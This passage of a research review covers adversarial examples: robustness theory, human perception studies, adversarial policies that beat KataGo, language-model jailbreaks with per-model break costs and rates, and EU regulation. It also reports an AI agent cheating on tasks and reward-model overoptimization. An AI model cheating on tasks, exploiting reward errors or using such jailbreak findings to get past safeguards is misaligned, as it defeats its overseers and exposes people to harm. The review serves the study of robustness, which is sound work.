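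Shafahi's team also tested whether large images are vulnerable simply because they have more pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel, and proved that this does not change the fundamental limit if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. They then compared 56-by-56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 network was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this partly to the greater complexity of photographs. They consider the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

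*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) used similar geometry to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This suggests that the vulnerability doesn't have to come from the training data, but training might still be able to remove it.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which any method must lose accuracy to gain robustness, even with unlimited data.

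The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless on its own. But their average is 0.03y plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

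Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is small compared with the noise, but it moves the average of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on them is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is safe, because that feature would have to change by more than 1 to switch sign, but it is only 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this choice. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

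(0.95/0.05) · δ = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The weak features are a simple version of the non-robust features that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues later looked for in photographs. Unusually, the attacker in this task can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that this does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the example with 10,000 features, someone who knew exactly how the data were generated would usually assign the altered input to the other class too, so the attack is closer to replacing a cat with a dog than to adding faint static to a cat.

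Tsipras's team also varied the amount of training data in experiments on images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. These results fit the earlier suggestion by Kurakin's team that adversarial training has a regularising effect.

### More data or more computation

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a robust classifier needs. In their main model, the two classes are clouds of points centred on θ and −θ in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ has a magnitude of about 1, while the noise in each coordinate is proportional to d^(1/4). With 10,000 dimensions, the noise is roughly ten times the signal, ignoring constants.

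A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. The classifier uses the example's coordinates as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the classifier sums 10,000 terms. It does not cancel out under attack, because the attacker can push every coordinate in the direction that its weight makes most harmful. Averaging about 100 examples shrinks the noise in the weights to the size of the signal. In general, for a fixed max-norm budget, a robust classifier needs about √d times as many examples, where d is the number of coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better.

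An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gave a practical reason to suspect a shortage of data. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. In a second theoretical model, every feature was either +1 or −1, and rounding each altered feature to the nearer value removed the need for extra examples. This matches experience with MNIST, where rounding pixels to black or white is an effective defence.

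The extra data may also be fairly easy to collect. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divided the error under attack into the ordinary error and a part that measures whether the answer changes when someone perturbs the input. Measuring the second part doesn't require knowing the right answer, so unlabelled pictures are enough. They found that such pictures improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), earlier researchers had proved that more data can sometimes widen the gap between robust and ordinary training.

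Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a lack of data was the main obstacle to robustness. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. The algorithm tests each candidate classifier on attacked versions of the examples and rejects those that do badly. This search can be impractical because the number of candidates can be exponentially large.

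They then constructed a task for which there is probably no practical way to learn a robust classifier. An algorithm can quickly learn a simple linear classifier for the task, but that classifier is not robust. A robust classifier also exists, but it depends on a pattern in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. The two classes are well separated in those directions, yet many of their averages match those of Gaussian noise. The proof covers algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, which include most standard methods, such as gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many of these averages to find a robust classifier.

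Bubeck, Lee and colleagues followed up with *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), which proved that another such task is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. Here cryptography makes the defender's task harder, whereas Goodfellow and Papernot had cited it as a field in which the defender has the advantage. Both constructions show that computation could be the obstacle, but they are not evidence that it is the obstacle in recognising a stop sign, because the researchers designed their tasks specifically to hide the robust pattern.

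### How large must a robust network be?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the size of a network that fits its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. A network with a large constant can change its answer abruptly between two nearly identical pictures. If a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, the law states that its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

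√(nd/p).

A network with about n parameters can roughly fit n training examples, but if each input has d dimensions, the network's Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit change in input) is at least about √d. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof starts with one fixed, smooth function. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value at almost every point, so it is very unlikely to fit n noisy labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the probability that it fits is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

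Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet in a section they called highly speculative. ImageNet has about 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each, but the values within a picture do not vary independently. They guessed that the effective dimension was a hundred or so times smaller than 200,000, and concluded that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the guessed dimension. They also cited an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, and networks of that size already existed.

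The law also assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits the training data closely enough for its average squared error to fall below the noise level. Stopping training earlier could avoid the limit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) still assumes noisy labels, but it extends the result to data without the special geometry that Bubeck and Sellke assumed, and to models whose output need not vary smoothly with their parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers another broad family of distributions. It also gives a version of the original law with explicit constants, but these are very weak. If the error is 0.1 below the noise level, the proved limit is about 1/5,000 of the square root above. The law is therefore more useful for showing how the required size grows than for predicting the size a particular network needs.

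A network can satisfy the law and still not be robust, because fitting the training images smoothly does not guarantee correct answers on new ones. Bartoldson's later experiments showed that the amount of training data matters as well as the size of the network.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

If two classes overlap, or nearly touch, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four image datasets. For each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance with the max norm. The table shows the smallest distance in each dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a selection of ImageNet classes.

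| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in several datasets, leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy training images from two of them. In every dataset, that distance was more than twice the attacker's budget, which is the furthest an attack may move an image. They also proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors under any attack with a budget below r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. It works because an image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

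This is a reply to Tsipras and colleagues, whose proof requires perturbations large enough to make the two classes' weak features look alike. Yang's team concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent, and blamed it on current training methods, which fit the training images much better than new ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced robust accuracy 50 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES, another robust training method, reduced the gap on SVHN from 33 points to 8 and raised robust accuracy on test images from 54% to 62%. On CIFAR-10, however, dropout slightly reduced the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

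The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. The max norm depends only on the value that differs most, so almost any two photographs are far apart, even two of the same dog. The perfect classifier in the proof also requires every possible picture of each class, and the theorem doesn't show how to learn it from a finite sample. The classes may also be closer together than the dataset suggests, since Bartoldson's team found CIFAR-10 images that no longer clearly showed their original class after changes within the usual limit.

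### Do people show that robustness is possible?

Bubeck and colleagues argued against the view that robustness is impossible by pointing out that people can recognise objects without being fooled by faint static. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a robust classifier exists, because the usual attacks need the classifier's gradients, and nobody can compute those for a human brain.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether pictures altered to fool neural networks would also fool people. They optimised each picture against ten networks, after adding a layer that blurred the image as the eye does. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 brightness levels, enough for the changes to be visible. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted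 further processing, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

People made more errors on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the extra errors did not come from visual noise alone. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the attackers' intended label more than half the time. The same kinds of picture fooled the team's two held-out test networks 57% to 89% of the time.

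With unlimited time, people generally gave the right answer. Elsayed's team offered two explanations. People may be more robust when they have time to use the brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lacked. Or they may still be highly vulnerable, but to different perturbations that an attacker cannot find using a network.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two versions of the same picture, often of something other than a cat, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They favoured the version that networks scored as more cat-like, by an average of about 4 to 6 percentage points above chance. This small preference was consistent and grew with the size of the change. Because participants had to choose one of the two pictures, the result doesn't mean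 that anyone mistook the object for a cat.

The wider evidence that people and networks see adversarial images alike is mixed. Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often identify the label a network had given to a fooling image or an altered digit. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues found that this agreement was weak and depended on the choice of images and possible answers. It fell to near chance when they controlled for these.

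Today's attacks fool people much less easily than they fool networks. That supports the view that better classifiers are possible, but it does not show how well people would resist an attacker who knew their visual system as well as a white-box attacker knows a network. It also does not rule out a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues noted that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. One experiment came slightly closer to a white-box attack on a brain. According to Veerabadran's team, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter pictures. Monkeys and people responded to the altered pictures as the network predicted, but the changes were easy to see.

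## Were small pixel changes the right problem for safety?

By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against small changes to pictures, and many gave security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes small, but could not find a convincing case.

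### Attackers with no reason to be subtle

Gilmer and his co-authors found that more than fifty of the papers they surveyed used the same rules. The attacker was given a random picture from a dataset and could change it only within a perturbation budget, measured in some norm. The researchers looked for a product or service that somebody would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle change often helps an attacker avoid suspicion, but they found no case in which an attacker who needed a larger change would have to give up.

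They also examined the scenarios that other papers had used as motivation. In one, a driver subtly alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But a person may check the photograph, so the driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people too. Someone who has to get past both a face-recognition system and a guard would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses. Spammers write their own messages rather than starting from a random one.

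The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures it is a large change in every norm.

An attacker may not need to change the pictures. In the "test set attack", he submits ordinary pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. This would take about 16 attempts on average against Bartoldson's robust CIFAR-10 network, which makes it an easier target than the most accurate ordinary network, where it would take about 200.

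Gilmer and his co-authors then tested Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its max-norm limit of 0.3. When they changed only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to zero, although the digits were still easy to read. In another test, they drew a line across each digit at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error. Training against small changes gave the network almost no protection from larger ones that would not confuse a person.

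This is a strong argument against presenting max-norm robustness as security for a real product. It also fits the record of real incidents, in which attackers mostly used simple tricks. The paper recommends starting from an attack that already happens. One example is a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to handle deliberately misspelled words.

### How often does an attacker have to turn up?

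Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, and the paper prints his view separately. The others held that a defence should count as making a system less secure if it causes more errors on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find, whether he can repeat them and whether they transfer to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one point near each picture, a vanishingly small fraction of the possible changes, yet most undefended networks misclassify it.

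He proposed weighing accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose that a share q of the inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier come from an attacker with a budget of 8/255. The best ordinary network is 99.50% accurate on clean images and, let us assume, always wrong under attack. Bartoldson's network scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if

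73.71 × q > (99.50 − 93.68) × (1 − q),

which means q has to be above about 7.3%. In the paper's own example, a robust network was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another network in the same comparison was never the best choice, however common the attackers were.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a successful attack opens a locked door and an ordinary error only makes somebody try again, the robust network could be worth using at a much lower share. The calculation also assumes that the attacker stays within the budget, which the paper had questioned.

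### Inputs that a reward-maximiser will visit

*Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), a workshop talk, went beyond security to discuss what these errors meant for systems that pursue goals. Goodfellow described alignment as learning and respecting human preferences. On that definition, researchers had worked on alignment for decades, since object recognition means learning how people prefer to categorise pictures.

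Goodfellow argued that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first. Like Amodei and colleagues, he compared maximising a learned reward to an adversarial attack. He also had doubts about proposals that a system act cautiously when unsure, because networks are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they classify correctly.

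Yet he began his list of future work by saying that adversarial examples in the max-norm ball, the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount, "are not the real problem". For alignment, he wanted researchers to define the problem by the inputs that reward-maximising agents will visit, which need not be within 8/255 per pixel of any photograph.

Searching harder for answers that a learned reward model scores highly can make a bad answer more likely, even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a system's possible answers is bad but gets a higher score than any good answer. If the system picks an answer at random, the chance of a bad one is 0.01%. If it generates 100 answers and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance is about 1%. With 10,000 answers, it is about 63%.

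Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a related effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised a language model harder against one of the small models, the score the small model gave kept rising, but the score the large model gave rose and then fell. This is good evidence that optimisation can exploit errors in a learned reward without any attacker, although the judge was a model rather than a person.

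Agents also still cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating on a task doesn't always involve a learned reward, so this figure is less direct evidence for Goodfellow's argument than the experiment with reward models.

### The case for a toy problem

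According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended max-norm changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and they hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best defences worked by training directly for a good score on the toy problem, and they didn't seem to carry over.

A toy problem can still be a useful test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Goodfellow and others, points out that even on tasks where a network is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing, far below the score of the least informed person. The guide therefore treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance.

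Carlini made a similar case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. His example was a photograph of a cat that a network labels "guacamole" after a tiny change. He admitted that this was not a real threat. But any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, the rules of the problem are exact, and a tester can use the gradient to search for errors automatically. If researchers can't make a network reliable under these conditions, he argued, they have little reason to expect success on vaguer tasks.

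Like Christiano, he thought imagining an attacker is also a good way to study accidents, although this works only if the attacker is good at searching.

Carlini told his audience that his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one small problem. He advised them to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of it, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. For example, if a model accepts pictures, a guarantee that no input will make it give dangerous instructions has to cover every tiny change to every picture. It might be easier to defend only against attackers with limited access or a limited number of attempts.

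However, the toy problem is unusually difficult in some ways, because the attacker knows all the weights and can adjust every pixel separately. Carlini accepted that it may have been too hard a problem to choose. He also thought that text might be easier to defend, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to choose from than with an image. The failure to solve the toy problem would be better evidence about AI systems in general if the same pattern appeared in a very different kind of system.

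### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides such a test. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. An attacker can only make legal moves, not change pixels. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule that prevented premature passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

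The researchers trained another adversary, which found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo (without the passing rule), which was set to play well above the level of the best people. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often that estimate fell only one move before it lost the ring.

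Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then exploited the same weakness to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. Giving KataGo more computing time did not remove the weakness. It still lost 36 of 50 games to the adversary when it examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

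KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of this adversarial training. They put another copy through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. They also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. Examining more positions makes a program stronger.

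| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, first adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, second adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that beat the December 2023 version used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other adversaries all captured rings of stones. People find the rings in different attacks much alike and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not learn to defend against such rings in general.

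The defences did make attacks harder. The second adversary in the nine-round experiment won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues thought a faster way of finding attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

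These experiments support Goodfellow's view that the important errors may lie far outside any small budget. They also support the view that the toy problem was informative because, as in the work on images, defences stopped known attacks but failed against new ones. Go also lacks the conflict between robustness and accuracy found in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, since a program that always makes the best move cannot be exploited. So neither that conflict nor the huge number of possible pixel changes can be the only reason robustness is hard to achieve.

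### Why language models are harder to test

A jailbreak gets a language model to comply with dangerous requests that its company trained it to refuse. *Position* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argued that problems like jailbreaks are harder than small pixel changes in three ways.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than small pixel changes. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Text also has no natural limit on how much the attacker may change the input, as pictures do, because instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever the user typed. When a model's weights are public, the attacker can even retrain it.

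Attacks on language models are also harder to defend against than small pixel changes. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, but can't make a similarly small change from one word to another, so gradients are much less helpful for finding attacks. People still find better attacks on language models than automatic searches do. This makes it hard to generate strong attacks for adversarial training, and a defence trained on known attacks may not stop new ones.

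Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers with a similar model may score almost perfectly because it misses the same harmful answers as the judge. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

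A model can also appear safe by refusing everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones. One part tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

Rando and colleagues argued that a rule that a language model should never output instructions for making a bomb is hard to define or test, because the same knowledge can take so many forms. They were answering the objection that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image errors, since bomb instructions are never acceptable, whereas "guacamole" is the right label for some pictures.

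### Do the safeguards hold?

Recent tests show more progress than the history of image defences would suggest. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still break the safeguards of every leading model, but that the time needed had risen over six months from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how hard models were to break, and Davies attributed the improvement to investment in engineering. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

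In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, compared four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

- FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.
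- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for less than $300.
- xAI's Grok 4.5 broke for $58 in every area tested, and for $24 in hacking alone.

FAR.AI's test assumed an attacker who made little effort, and it left out some known attacks. FAR.AI warned that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. Surviving the test is therefore weaker evidence than surviving an adaptive attack. Even so, the gap between the models was large, and FAR.AI said defences already in use elsewhere could have stopped every attack that worked.

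The results are notable partly because of who ran the test. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, co-authored both Go papers. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him, describes him as having been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently.

Language-model companies have some advantages that defenders lack in the max-norm problem. An image classifier in those tests must label every picture, while the attacker studies its weights in private. A company can keep its model's weights secret, let the model refuse to answer, filter questions and answers, and use other systems to monitor the model's reasoning. Gilmer and his co-authors made a similar point in 2018, when they advised defenders to look for protection outside the classifier as well as within it.

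Rando and colleagues were less reassured by this kind of layered defence. Secrecy and complexity make it harder for outsiders to test a system properly, and a model can resist most attempts without being secure against the best one. In Gray Swan's latest figures, from November 2026, for example, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice the attacker and close the account, but a low failure rate per attempt is not enough on its own.

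Rando's team still recommended small, exact problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. For research on real security, they thought it was enough to show that an attack could do clear and immediate harm. They also argued that researchers who can't solve carefully defined problems have little hope of solving broader ones. FAR.AI's results count somewhat against this claim, since some companies made their models much harder to misuse while the max-norm problem remained unsolved. But those companies increased the effort an attack takes and did not prove that attacks were impossible.

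### What official texts require

Official texts now cover a broader range of attacks than most papers on image classifiers did. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists adversarial examples under "evasion" attacks on systems that make predictions. It has a separate section for attacks, such as jailbreaks, on generative systems. The taxonomy is guidance and does not set a minimum level of robustness.

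Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. That description covers visible changes as well as invisible ones. The article specifies no norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

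These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that regulation to July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for standalone systems.

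The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish technical standards that explain how to comply. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In practice, the standards will therefore strongly influence which attacks a provider has to test, including whether small pixel changes are among them.
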